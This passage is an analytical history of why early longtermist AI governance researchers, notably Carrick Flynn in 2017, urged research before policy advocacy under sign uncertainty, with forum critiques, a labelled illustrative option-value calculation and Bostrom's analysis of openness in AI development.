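# Caution about policy action in early longtermist AI governance, 2017–2022, and why it changed

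## What sign uncertainty is, and who had to act under it

Longtermist AI governance is work on the rules and institutions around artificial intelligence (AI) by people whose main concern is the long-term future. It includes research, policy work, advocacy and training new people. From about 2017 to 2022 the field was small, and many of its members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. They thought advanced AI might change the world as much as any earlier technology, perhaps within decades and perhaps disastrously. Yet they recommended very few policies. They put research and career-building first and warned one another against campaigning early for new laws. In 2022 and 2023, people in the field began to name policies they favoured, and some went on to campaign for them.

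Much of the early caution came from sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do more good (a plus sign) or more harm (a minus sign). *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 post by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, gives the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe. A group that wants such regulation may doubt that it can get it, since legislators may not listen and companies may lobby against the bill. This is doubt about tractability, which every campaign faces to some degree. But the group may also doubt whether getting the regulation would be good. Tighter rules might reduce the risk of catastrophe by restraining careless developers, but they might also increase it by giving the lead in AI to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

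These doubts have different consequences. A campaign that fails wastes money and time, but one that succeeds at the wrong thing does damage, and more skilled campaigners do more of it. A chance of harm therefore lowers a grant's expected value more than an equal chance of failure does. More money and skill can help when a goal is hard to reach, but not when nobody knows whether the goal is worth pursuing.

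Open Philanthropy's second example was deliberately speeding up AI development. This might make politics less zero-sum by increasing economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare for dangerous systems. The same post describes sign uncertainty as more common in AI governance than in Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. That difference helps explain why Open Philanthropy could spend freely on technical research while hesitating over policy.

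### The terms of the debate

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Toby Ord argued for it by pointing to the scale of that future. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord (2019) told his audience that humanity could survive for billions of years, but that it has also gained the power to destroy itself. Existential risk is the chance of an event that would take away all of that future, either by ending human history or by permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

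Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a term that did not depend on machines resembling people. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he explained that a system that only sped up scientific research, or only made surveillance far more powerful, could qualify. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and admitted that most of the conversations behind that figure were undocumented.

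An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI" but less specific than a single intervention. For example, licensing large training runs, the computations that produce the biggest AI models, is an intermediate goal, while drafting a particular licensing bill is an intervention. Nearly everyone in the field shared the final aim, so disputes about sign were mostly about intermediate goals. The field came to use the term "strategic clarity" for knowing which of these goals would help, well enough to commit money and staff to them.

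Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives difficult or impossible. Carrick Flynn, who managed an AI strategy programme at Oxford, argued in 2017 for doing research before policy work. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he gave two examples of path dependence: a group that has just lobbied successfully for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

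Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Anyone who is unsure of a policy's sign and expects to learn more has a reason to wait, but only as long as nobody else closes off the choice in the meantime. Path dependence can therefore count against waiting as well as for it. If other people's early laws are hard to undo, those who stayed out of the drafting also lose options.

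### Why a long view hides the sign

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that, once noticed, would overturn a conclusion about what to do rather than just adjust a plan. He compared discovering one to the moment when a hiker who has carefully fine-tuned a route by compass notices that the magnet has come loose, making all the fine-tuning worthless.

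He also worked through an example in which each new idea of this kind reverses the answer. The question was whether people who care about humanity's future should support more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. The promise of better medicine and clean energy is a reason to support it, but the technology could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. Funding looks right again if someone will develop nanotechnology sooner or later, because responsible people had better get there before irresponsible ones. It looks wrong once more if the responsible people are already ahead, because extra money would then only shorten the time left to prepare.

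The engineer Eric Drexler countered that serious preparation begins only when a serious project does, and that a project that starts early, from a lower base, takes longer to finish, so starting at once would give more time to prepare. Bostrom then considered superintelligent AI, which could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, whereas nanotechnology could not remove the dangers of AI. This is a reason to delay nanotechnology. But a small group that openly opposed the funding would antagonize the scientists it needed to persuade about safeguards, and would probably not change the budget.

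Each of these steps is reasonable, and Bostrom saw no reason to think he had found the last one. He noted that the same pattern of argument could fit other technologies with large benefits and dangers. But the case is an illustration, and it doesn't show how often the answers to real policy questions reverse in this way. Some may settle after one or two steps.

Ordinary plans seldom have this problem, and Bostrom gave several reasons why. Billions of people have tried to raise families and build careers, with plenty of feedback on what works. But someone trying to do the most good across all of future history is aiming at events nobody has experienced. Bostrom also thought humanity might be close enough to a turning point to see some of the forces that will shape the future, but not close enough to know how to use them.

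The regulation example has the same difficulty. A statute affects the long-term future by changing how companies behave, which affects where the best research happens, then who leads when transformative AI arrives, and finally how carefully they act. A mistake about any one of these links can mean that a regulation expected to help does harm instead. A city that restricts car exhaust can check its air monitors the next winter, but a government that restricts AI development for the sake of the next century has no comparable measurement, and if the policy contributes to a catastrophe, the government will find out too late to correct it.

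Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on advanced AI, pointed out in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that people who want to change the course of civilisation cannot run several experiments and compare the results. His programme therefore concentrated on building up fields of research, partly because a funder can measure a field's growth. Dewey conceded that this might not be the right strategy. Counting researchers made field-building easier to manage, but it gave little indication of whether any policy they might one day recommend would do more good than harm.

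There were also more obvious ways to do harm. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford, warned that advocates who told governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals, and said too little about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Poor or sensational work could also discredit the subject. He judged that research was probably worth more than advocacy at the time, because there were few good proposals to advocate. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a later piece of career advice, pointed to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic of several independent actors to take a step that the others have rightly avoided.

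### A small circle

The intellectual centre of the field was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about human civilisation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made AI the institute's best-known subject. The political scientist Allan Dafoe led its AI governance group, now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) dates the group's launch at Oxford to 2017, while GovAI traces its history to Yale in 2016 and its start as an Oxford centre to 2018. GovAI left the university in 2021. FHI closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with the university's philosophy faculty over hiring and fundraising.

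Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Sandberg records that Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

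Smaller donors could give through what became the Long-Term Future Fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, announced it in February 2017 as one of four pooled funds. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy decided alone where the fund's money went. The sums were modest at first, with $118,342 taken in by the time of an early *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*.

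The fourth organisation, 80,000 Hours, gave career advice. It published Brundage's guide and promoted it in June 2017 with a podcast interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). The guide was an obvious place to begin for a graduate who had read about AI risk and wanted to help.

Very few people worked in the field, which Flynn called "currently tiny". Sandberg marks the launch of FHI's governance programme with a photograph in which nine people are named, including Bostrom. Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of all work on AI policy concerned the highly capable systems that might come later. His "nearly comprehensive" list of places that did serious long-term research had eight entries, even after later edits to the guide, and three of those were AI companies or their laboratories. Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to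 build a field of AI strategy or where to find people with the right skills, and that few other funders had appeared.

They also read one another's drafts. Brundage thanked seventeen people for comments on his guide, including Flynn, Dafoe and Beckstead. Flynn published his essay a few months later and thanked twelve, including Brundage, Dafoe, and Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Five of those twelve appear beside him in the launch photograph. Beckstead and Karnofsky commented on Vaughan's *EA Funds beta launch* (2017), which described the fund Beckstead would run. Beckstead and Dewey had both worked at FHI before they joined Open Philanthropy, which funded FHI.

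This affects how much weight the caution deserves. Flynn reported a "wide consensus in the community" against proposing concrete policy too early, and he was probably right that it existed. But staff at the four organisations had commented on each other's reasoning, so their judgements were not independent. Some of those involved saw the problem. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) acknowledged that drawing every fund manager from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy might deprive donors of a variety of perspectives, and Karnofsky warned that his main technical advisers on AI were close friends and not a representative sample of researchers. The reviewers also did not agree on everything, and Flynn recorded several of their objections in his endnotes. But the field lacked a sizeable group of people who shared its concern about transformative AI and had formed their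 views elsewhere.

### What governments wanted in 2016 and 2017

Governments had begun to take an interest in AI, but seldom in the kind that worried longtermists. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Later that year the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and a British House of Commons committee reported on robotics and AI. Brundage recommended the White House report as a summary of the best thinking on short-term policy, by which he meant questions such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms and job losses.

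In July 2017 the Chinese government issued a national plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A commenter under Flynn's essay, who claimed an inside view of Washington, wrote that policymakers there had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had certainly noticed Putin's remark. The commenter also reported that think tanks were starting AI programmes and predicted that the subject would not stay neglected for long. Another commenter found that people in politics were preparing for job losses from existing kinds of AI and assumed that general AI, which could do most of what people can, was more than twenty years away.

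Two forum comments are weak evidence of the political mood in a capital, but they fit the official reports of the time. Legislators showed little interest in rules on advanced AI, so anyone who wanted such rules in late 2017 would first have had to create that interest. Officials would probably have paid most attention to the argument about national rivalry, but Brundage feared that this argument would bring on an arms race.

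## Carrick Flynn's 2017 case for research before policy

Flynn published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on 27 September 2017, the same month Putin made his remark about AI and ruling the world. The essay is mostly career advice. Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for more than a year, and he thought that most people who wanted to work on AI governance, including very talented ones, would be unable to contribute directly for some time. He explained why and suggested what they could do in the meantime. He wrote in a personal capacity and warned that his views might change.

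More than twenty later posts and comments link to Flynn's 2017 essay, among them a 2020 guide for AI governance reading groups, a 2020 career guide for Europeans and a 2021 report on grants.

### The argument

Flynn did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main strategic questions about advanced AI are entangled. They are vague, and the answer to each depends on the answers to others, so ordinary research cannot yet settle them.
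2. Until somebody makes progress on these questions, nobody can tell whether most AI policies would do more good or more harm.
3. Early moves in policy are hard to reverse.
4. Therefore, apart from a few robust recommendations, people should hold off from proposing policies. They should work on the entangled questions if they can, and otherwise build careers from which they can act quickly once the answers arrive.

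Flynn reported a "wide consensus in the community" that it was important "not to act or propose concrete policy in this space prematurely". He gave five examples of questions nobody could yet answer. Should intellectual-property law for machine learning be tighter or looser? Should there be a national AI lab? Should the government spend more on AI research? How should it regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator? And should there be strict liability for AI accidents, so that someone has to pay for the damage even if nobody was careless?

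Flynn only posed the question about a national lab, but the answer depends on several connected issues. A government lab might handle dangerous systems more carefully than competing companies would, but it might also lead other governments to decide they need their own. Which effect would be larger depends on how rivals interpret the lab. Their interpretation depends partly on whether they expect AI to advance gradually or in a sudden jump, because a sudden jump would give the leader more to gain. A specialist in science funding or Chinese politics could help with part of this problem, but no established discipline had methods for the whole.

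As an example of progress, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on a draft, wanted a good list of the ways AI might develop, clear enough for people to say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in scenario C. Writers such as Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each put forward a different picture of AI development but had found it difficult even to explain their pictures to one another. Garfinkel's suggestion makes the idea of sign uncertainty more precise. People may agree on a policy's effect in each scenario and still not know its sign, because they don't know which scenario they are in. Research could help by narrowing down the scenarios or by finding policies that do well in nearly all of them.

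Although Flynn favoured holding off from policy, he urged readers to seek positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, even if their chances were low. He also suggested lobbying, party politics, public relations and work as a political staffer. He thought the answers to the research questions might come late, and that many skilled people would then have to act at short notice in a very narrow window. Organisations also had to grow, and FHI alone expected to fill four operations jobs within a few months. One reviewer pointed out a circular problem: the field badly needed new institutions, but people could not know which ones to build until they had answered more of the basic questions.

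Flynn's career advice fits somewhat awkwardly with his advice to wait. If a bill on strict liability is coming up for a vote, a congressional staffer has to give their employer a recommendation that week, whether or not the strategists have finished their work. Readers who followed the career advice and got such jobs would therefore have to take positions on questions Flynn considered open, or find reasons to stay quiet in jobs that reward people for having opinions.

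Flynn's essay divided the work into strategy research and "policy implementation", which included lobbying and politics. Jade Leung, another reviewer, asked where this left policy research, meaning the study of which legal and administrative mechanisms could carry out a strategy. The omission matters because the arguments about irreversibility apply mainly to advocacy: laws are hard to repeal, whereas a study comparing liability rules doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Yet Flynn's summary put "many areas of concrete policy research" on hold along with implementation. He may have meant only that such research would be wasted without a strategic direction, which is a much weaker argument than the one about doing harm.

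### Disentanglement research

Flynn called this preparatory work "disentanglement research", which he defined as research in an area so new that its core concepts, questions and methods are all poorly defined. He called the term "squishy" and "made-up", and said the idea owed a lot to conversations with Garfinkel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. The wiki of the EA Forum, where the essay appeared, credits him with coining the term in its entry *Disentanglement research*. The term refers to a way of working that could apply in any field, and AI strategy was a field that needed a lot of it.

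His main example of someone who did it well was Bostrom. When a reader asked which existing disciplines came closest, Flynn said very good analytic philosophy, and added that mathematicians, theoretical physicists and model builders often seemed to do something similar (*All of carrickflynn's Comments + Replies*). He also named Thomas Schelling, who analysed nuclear strategy as a form of bargaining, and the economist Ronald Coase.

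Flynn did not claim to know how successful disentanglement researchers had changed the way others thought about a subject. He had tried this research himself and failed, and had seen people he considered much more capable struggle with it. He thought it took a distinct aptitude, like an aptitude for languages, and that the only good sign of it was past success. His best advice to beginners was to read around, pick a topic and "do magic". Leung was more practical, listing possible products such as a conceptual model of one part of the field, showing its variables and how they are linked, or a breakdown of a future scenario into hypotheses that cover every possibility without overlapping.

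Some readers found the idea unclear or discouraging. One commenter searched the websites of FHI and another research institute for the term, found nothing, and asked for three examples of good disentanglement research, with a short summary of each. Another wrote that the essay had made them aware of the problem but discouraged them from helping, because the skill was so rare that they probably lacked it. This reader proposed that Bostrom or someone like him design a one- or two-page essay test and grade the results. In June 2019, someone on the forum was still asking how to define the term.

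Some reviewers doubted that disentanglement was as central as Flynn claimed. By his account, the disagreement was mainly about how many well-defined questions the field already had and how far the answers would go towards sound policy recommendations. If there were plenty of such questions, economists, lawyers and political scientists could start at once, and the shortage of people like Bostrom would be a smaller problem. Flynn partly accepted this. He asked for experts in Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting, quantitative social science and law, and for people who had worked at a high level in diplomacy or defence, but he still thought disentanglement was the greatest need.

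### The recommendations Flynn considered robust

In an endnote, Flynn wrote that he thought the field could already recommend that governments fund safety research, commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit everyone), and avoid arms races. He tentatively added that governments could fund joint research projects in relatively neutral countries, firmly committed to the common good principle and open to any state that wanted to join. One reviewer warned that even this short list might be controversial.

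Flynn printed Brundage's doubts about the joint projects. Brundage wrote that arms races were probably bad, but that there were many conceivable ways to avoid them and nobody knew which was best. A big new international project could create new opportunities for information to leak, and it might politicize AI more than was desirable. Governments could instead offer money and computer hardware to existing developers that agreed to inspections. This too would have advantages and disadvantages, and Brundage did not claim to know which approach was better. He thought detailed proposals were generally unlikely to be robust while there were so many gaps in the field's knowledge.

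His comment points to a weakness in the whole list. "Avoid arms races" is easy to accept because it leaves out the method. A minister who agreed with it would still have to choose between, say, an inspection scheme and a joint laboratory, and would again face doubts about whether either would do more good than harm. The common good principle has the same problem. Funding safety research is the most specific of Flynn's recommendations and the closest to something a government could budget for. The list was therefore a smaller exception to the rule about waiting than it looked. The joint projects also remained an open question. One commenter was enthusiastic about them but had found almost nothing written on the subject, and suggested making them a research priority.

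In the essay's ninth endnote, Flynn explained why he distrusted ordinary political judgement about AI policy. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law, government regulation, opposition to autonomous weapons and wide public attention to the problems of AI might all be bad, and that invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He found these conclusions very counter-intuitive, and he stressed that the arguments were weak and that people had made them only to explore the possibilities. He did not spell them out, but one may have been that if competition makes developers careless, a market with fewer companies might be safer.

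This is evidence that familiar rules of thumb could fail, but Flynn drew a stronger conclusion than it supports. Clever people can construct a minimally plausible argument against almost any policy. A weak argument that antitrust enforcement is harmful should perhaps lower supporters' confidence in enforcement from 80 percent to 70, and they may still have good reason to support it. Counter-arguments justify waiting only if they bring the odds fairly close to even, and Flynn did not argue that these did.

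### Why early moves might be hard to undo

Flynn's examples of irreversibility were laws and arms races, but his readers already knew the general argument. Six months earlier, *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) had applied it to the effective altruism movement. Its examples of decisions that might be difficult to reverse were making the movement's brand explicitly political and letting the movement grow large. A small and politically neutral movement can become large or political later, but the reverse is much harder, so if the movement is unsure which is better, it has a reason to stay as it is for the time being.

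Economists use similar reasoning about public investment. According to the OECD, the usual rules for comparing costs and benefits need adjusting when a decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn more. The value of waiting in such cases is called quasi-option value. A fishing fleet is a standard example of an irreversible cost, because trawlers are hard to convert to other uses if the fish disappear. All three conditions must hold. If nothing more can be learned, waiting only delays a decision that will be just as uncertain later.

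The EA Forum's *Option value* entry includes a further condition, that the decision can be delayed. A later forum post, *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, describes the common form of the argument as relying on the same assumption, that a group can't undo the action but can still take it later if it holds back now. Schubert and Garfinkel's examples mostly meet this condition, because a movement has considerable control over its own brand and size. A debate on liability does not, since legislators could settle it without the longtermists.

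The argument from irreversibility is therefore a good reason for a movement to hesitate before becoming known for political campaigning, a likely side effect of early advocacy. It is a weaker reason to stay out of a debate that other people are about to settle.

Some of the policies in Flynn's five questions would also be harder to reverse than others. A legislature can raise or lower a research budget every year. Courts and legislatures can change liability rules too, but more slowly. A national lab would be harder to close because it has staff, a building and, before long, supporters in the legislature. Flynn wrote that path dependence develops quickly "in many areas", which is plausible, but he did not say which of his examples he meant.

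### The commenters' replies

The most thorough criticism came from klevanoff, a forum user who claimed an inside view of Washington (*All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*). The commenter agreed with most of the essay but not with the consensus against acting prematurely, arguing that many problems in AI strategy were "wicked", a planner's term for problems with no agreed definition or final solution. If so, confidence in most recommendations would always be fairly low, and at some point the drawbacks of further research would outweigh its benefits.

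Klevanoff then used Flynn's point about path dependence to argue against him. If early policies are hard to undo, people who care less about rigour and welfare gain an advantage by passing theirs first. Inaction by AI strategists "will not mean an absence of policy", klevanoff wrote, but only less carefully considered policy. Path dependence also applies to advisers, because officials tend to go back to those they already know, which gives early advisers influence that latecomers find hard to match. The first people to explain AI to policymakers can also present it as a safety issue before somebody else presents it as a source of military advantage.

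Klevanoff saw some benefits even in early mistakes. Critics of a published proposal find problems that its authors missed, and because years usually pass between an idea and a law, there is time to correct them. Klevanoff also argued that mistakes that are hard to foresee are better made while the stakes are low. Klevanoff admitted that this works only for reversible mistakes and that nobody knew for certain which ones were reversible, and so recommended research on path dependence in policymaking. Klevanoff ended the comment by asking for more careful thought about how much uncertainty was tolerable, not for immediate action.

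In *All of capybaralet's Comments + Replies*, the user capybaralet questioned whether the research would ever finish. In some policy areas there might be only one to five years to act, and even successful disentanglement might not make the right goals clear enough. capybaralet compared trying to foresee everything that could go wrong with a policy to trying to do the same for the design of an AI system. Mistakes in policy were more likely to be correctable, although capybaralet conceded that correcting them could still be very hard or impossible. It might therefore be better to start with something, such as a programme to build international connections between AI ethics and safety researchers, then observe the results and improve it.

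Ryan Carey, replying to capybaralet, wanted less emphasis on disentanglement and more contact with the institutions themselves. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and Carey suspected that people understand such complex organisations mostly through experience. He thought that if ten smart effective altruists drew up a neat and exhaustive set of hypotheses about the medical establishment, which he knew, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. Since people with high-level experience were hard to recruit, he suggested that members of the field could work inside these institutions on less important issues in the meantime.

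Carey and Flynn both wanted people to go into government. Flynn wanted them to carry out a direction that strategists had worked out, while Carey wanted them to supply much of the knowledge needed to choose that direction. Another commenter similarly suggested that people concerned about very capable future systems should first build a reputation in AI policy by working on issues politicians already cared about, such as job losses. If these commenters were right, staying out of policy delayed the benefits of good advice and also removed one of the best ways to learn what good advice would be.

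### When waiting pays: an illustration

Neither Flynn nor the commenters put numbers on their claims. The following example is invented, but it helps to show what they disagreed about.

Suppose a group is considering an irreversible policy with a 60 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units. Waiting for research delays the policy, which reduces the good or harm it would do to 70 units. If the research shows whether the policy is good or harmful, the group adopts it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42. If the research fails to show this, the odds stay the same and waiting is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. If the research succeeds with probability *p*, waiting is worth 42*p* + 14(1 − *p*), which is more than 20 when *p* is above about 21 percent.

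So far the example supports Flynn, since even a one-in-four chance of the research succeeding would justify the delay. Klevanoff's objection changes the result. Suppose that other people pass harmful policies while the group waits, that these policies do 25 worth of harm, and that acting now would have prevented them. Then even if the research is certain to succeed, waiting is worth only 42 − 25 = 17, which is less than the 20 from acting now.

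The table includes three further variations. In one, the group can repeal a bad policy after it has done half its harm. In the other two, the policy's chance of being good is 50 percent and 90 percent, respectively.

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait, research succeeds | Wait, research fails | Waiting is better if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 42 | 14 | above 21% |
| Others' policies cost 25 during the wait | 20 | 17 | −11 | never high enough |
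| Repeal prevents half of the harm | 40 | 42 | 28 | above 86% |
| Policy is 50% likely to be good | 0 | 35 | 0 | anything above zero |
| Policy is 90% likely to be good | 80 | 63 | 56 | never high enough |

Flynn's case is very strong when the odds are close to even and the harm is permanent. It weakens quickly as the odds move away from even or the harm becomes easier to reverse. With the payoffs in the starting example, a group that is more than about 77 percent confident in a policy should act at once, even if research would certainly settle the question. So it matters whether the arguments in the ninth endnote bring the odds close to even or only slightly reduce a fairly high confidence.

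The quantity Flynn wrote most about was the chance that research would succeed, and much of what he wrote implies that it was low. Very few people could do disentanglement research, nobody knew how to find or train more of them, and he had watched capable people fail. A reader who took this at face value might well have put the chance of a clear answer within a few years below 21 percent. Flynn was more hopeful, because he believed that even a little progress would open up large areas of work to other researchers. But he named no date or result after which the field should stop waiting. He wanted it to wait "until the overall strategic picture is clear", which might never happen in a field full of wicked problems.

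The assumption that payoffs shrink to 70 percent is also open to dispute, and Flynn had a good reply to it. In his plan, people would spend the waiting time gaining skills and influence. If this made the group 50 percent more effective by the time it acted, later payoffs would grow to 150 percent. Waiting would then be worth 90 if the research succeeded and 30 if it failed, so it would be better than acting now in either case. Klevanoff expected the opposite, because people in policy circles gain influence by making recommendations. Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on the job. A law student loses little by waiting three years, but a think-tank analyst who offers no proposals for that long may lose their audience.

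The figure of 25 for the harm from bad policies is also uncertain. It counts against waiting only if the group could have prevented those policies, and in 2017 a field this small could probably have prevented very few. Policies that would have passed anyway would do the same harm under either choice, so they don't affect the comparison. But a group with so little influence also could not have done much damage by advocating the wrong policy, apart from harming its own reputation. The main exception is the arms race that Brundage feared, which even a small group might have helped to start.

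### "No longer endorsed"

The essay now has the words "No longer endorsed" above its summary. The note is undated and gives no explanation, so it is unclear whether Flynn gave up the whole argument, the emphasis on disentanglement, or just career advice that had gone out of date. About three years after publication, a reader asked in the comments whether disentanglement had progressed and whether there were more opportunities in policy. The thread contains no reply from him. The career article that warned of the unilateralist's curse still linked to the essay in November 2021.

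Flynn's own career moved towards concrete policy. According to *Carrick Flynn*, a biography published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he was the founding assistant director of what became GovAI and later a research fellow at CSET, where he worked on AI policy and on national security and technology law. In 2022 he ran for Congress. He may have changed his mind, but this shift also followed the advice he had given readers in the essay.

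In 2017, Brundage considered research more valuable than advocacy. He later announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he would work on both AI policy research and advocacy, because he did not expect AI to turn out as well as it could "without a concerted effort to make it so".

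## What the strategy research produced

Flynn's case for waiting depended on the research making progress. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Oxford and a few other places published a list of qualities to look for in AI policies, an analysis of openness in AI development, a long research agenda and an essay on what such research is for. They made some progress in untangling the field's questions, as Flynn had wanted, but much less in working out which policies to favour.

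### Qualities to look for in a policy

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assumed for the sake of argument that machines far more capable than people might arrive this century, and asked how that should change what people want from government. They looked for changes of direction that people with different starting points could all accept, without trying to settle disputes about, say, how much economic equality matters. They called this a "vector field" approach. In their notation, someone who now gives equality a weight of *X* should give it a weight of *f*(*X*) in the special circumstances of advanced AI, where *f* might add a certain amount.

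One of those circumstances is that everyone shares the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to it, so anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to want her to share in the benefits. Another is how much wealth AI could create. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 percent of it could pay every person $40,000 a year. Even slight generosity would then be enough, and ensuring that there was some would matter more than raising the average.

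The paper ended with twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, and left concrete proposals to further research. Some of the twelve conflict. The list includes both speedy progress and safety but gives no way to weigh them against each other, so it cannot tell a government whether to slow AI down. Another desideratum is that somebody should be able to stabilise the world, possibly through intensive global surveillance, if a failure of cooperation would otherwise be catastrophic. This helps explain how people could argue that invasive surveillance might be good, one of the counter-intuitive conclusions Flynn had reported in 2017. But the argument depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, which the paper does not estimate. One reader, in *Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, could not tell what the paper's goal was or how complete the authors thought the list was.

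### Openness: one question taken apart

The best example of untangling is Bostrom's 2017 journal article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu published much of their research, and OpenAI, then a new laboratory, had made openness part of its brand. People who worked on AI safety disagreed about whether this was wise, as Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI*.

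Bostrom thought that almost any increase in openness would do more good than harm in the near term, because useful techniques would spread sooner and at little cost. The effect on new research was less clear. Companies may invest less in ideas that rivals can copy, but open research avoids duplicated work, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concluded that a laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, while a rule forcing everyone to be open might speed it up or slow it down.

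For the long term, he considered the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good. Openness could affect both by changing how fast AI progresses, how close the race is and how many outsiders are involved.

Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so additional openness would help them less than it would help everyone else. But if superintelligent AI arrived before other dangers, such as engineered organisms, it might remove them. Nearly 1 percent of humanity dies each year, so people who care mostly about those alive today have a strong reason to want the benefits soon, while people who give future generations equal weight should care more about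 existential risk. Bostrom gave all these considerations little weight because a bit more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly.

He was more worried about the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, and the lead shrinks. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it to do the same. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

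But openness does this harm only if secrecy would have given the leader a long enough lead to pause, and only if the safety work can't be finished in advance. A leader that would have been just three months ahead even with secrecy could not have paused for six months without losing its lead. To know whether openness would do this harm, one would have to know how large the leader's margin would be and how late the safety work has to be done, and nobody knew either in 2017.

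Openness also affects who ends up with power. It makes a monopoly by one developer less likely, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for openness. If computing power is the main constraint, openness favours those who are already rich and powerful, because they can buy the most, but it favours small groups if only one last idea is missing.

Bostrom illustrated the second possibility with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The team's chance of finding all *k* ideas is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times the lone researcher's.

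In an invented example where *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten members, the team's chance of finding a single idea is about 6.6 times the lone researcher's. Under complete secrecy, where everyone has to find all five ideas, it is about 13,000 times, and the lone researcher can hardly compete. If four of the five are already public, the team's advantage falls back to 6.6 times.

Openness also puts advanced AI in more hands, which makes global coordination harder. Bostrom feared that some future technology might make mass destruction easy and defence against it difficult, so that the world would need very strong coordination to survive. On balance, he thought the political effects of a closer race would probably increase existential risk.

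But openness also lets outsiders help with safety. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get more feedback from tests on performance. Outside critics may therefore contribute more to safety than to capability.

Bostrom then considered different kinds of openness separately. In the table, a dash means that he named no distinct effect.

| What a developer shares | Speed of progress | Closeness of the race | Concentration of power | Bostrom's overall view |
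|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably somewhat faster | Closer | Monopoly less likely; effect on existing powers unclear | Good in the near term, but may be harmful close to superintelligence |
| Safety methods | — | Closer only if other technical secrets leak too | — | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | — | Possibly more intense | Easier for a government to take over | Mixed |
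| Goals and governance | — | Less pressure to cut corners | Favours projects whose aims many people share | Generally good |

The main danger from openness about science and code comes late, so a developer might publish now and stop later. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now" while creating the ability not to share. But a reversible policy of openness is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits. And if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, starting open gives up option value.

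This is close to the scenario analysis that Garfinkel had asked for. The article also gave developers some practical advice, which was to share their safety methods and be frank about their goals. Whether to publish research and code was a harder decision. The article did not conclude whether publishing would do more good than harm, but it identified the facts that would settle the question.

### An agenda without priorities

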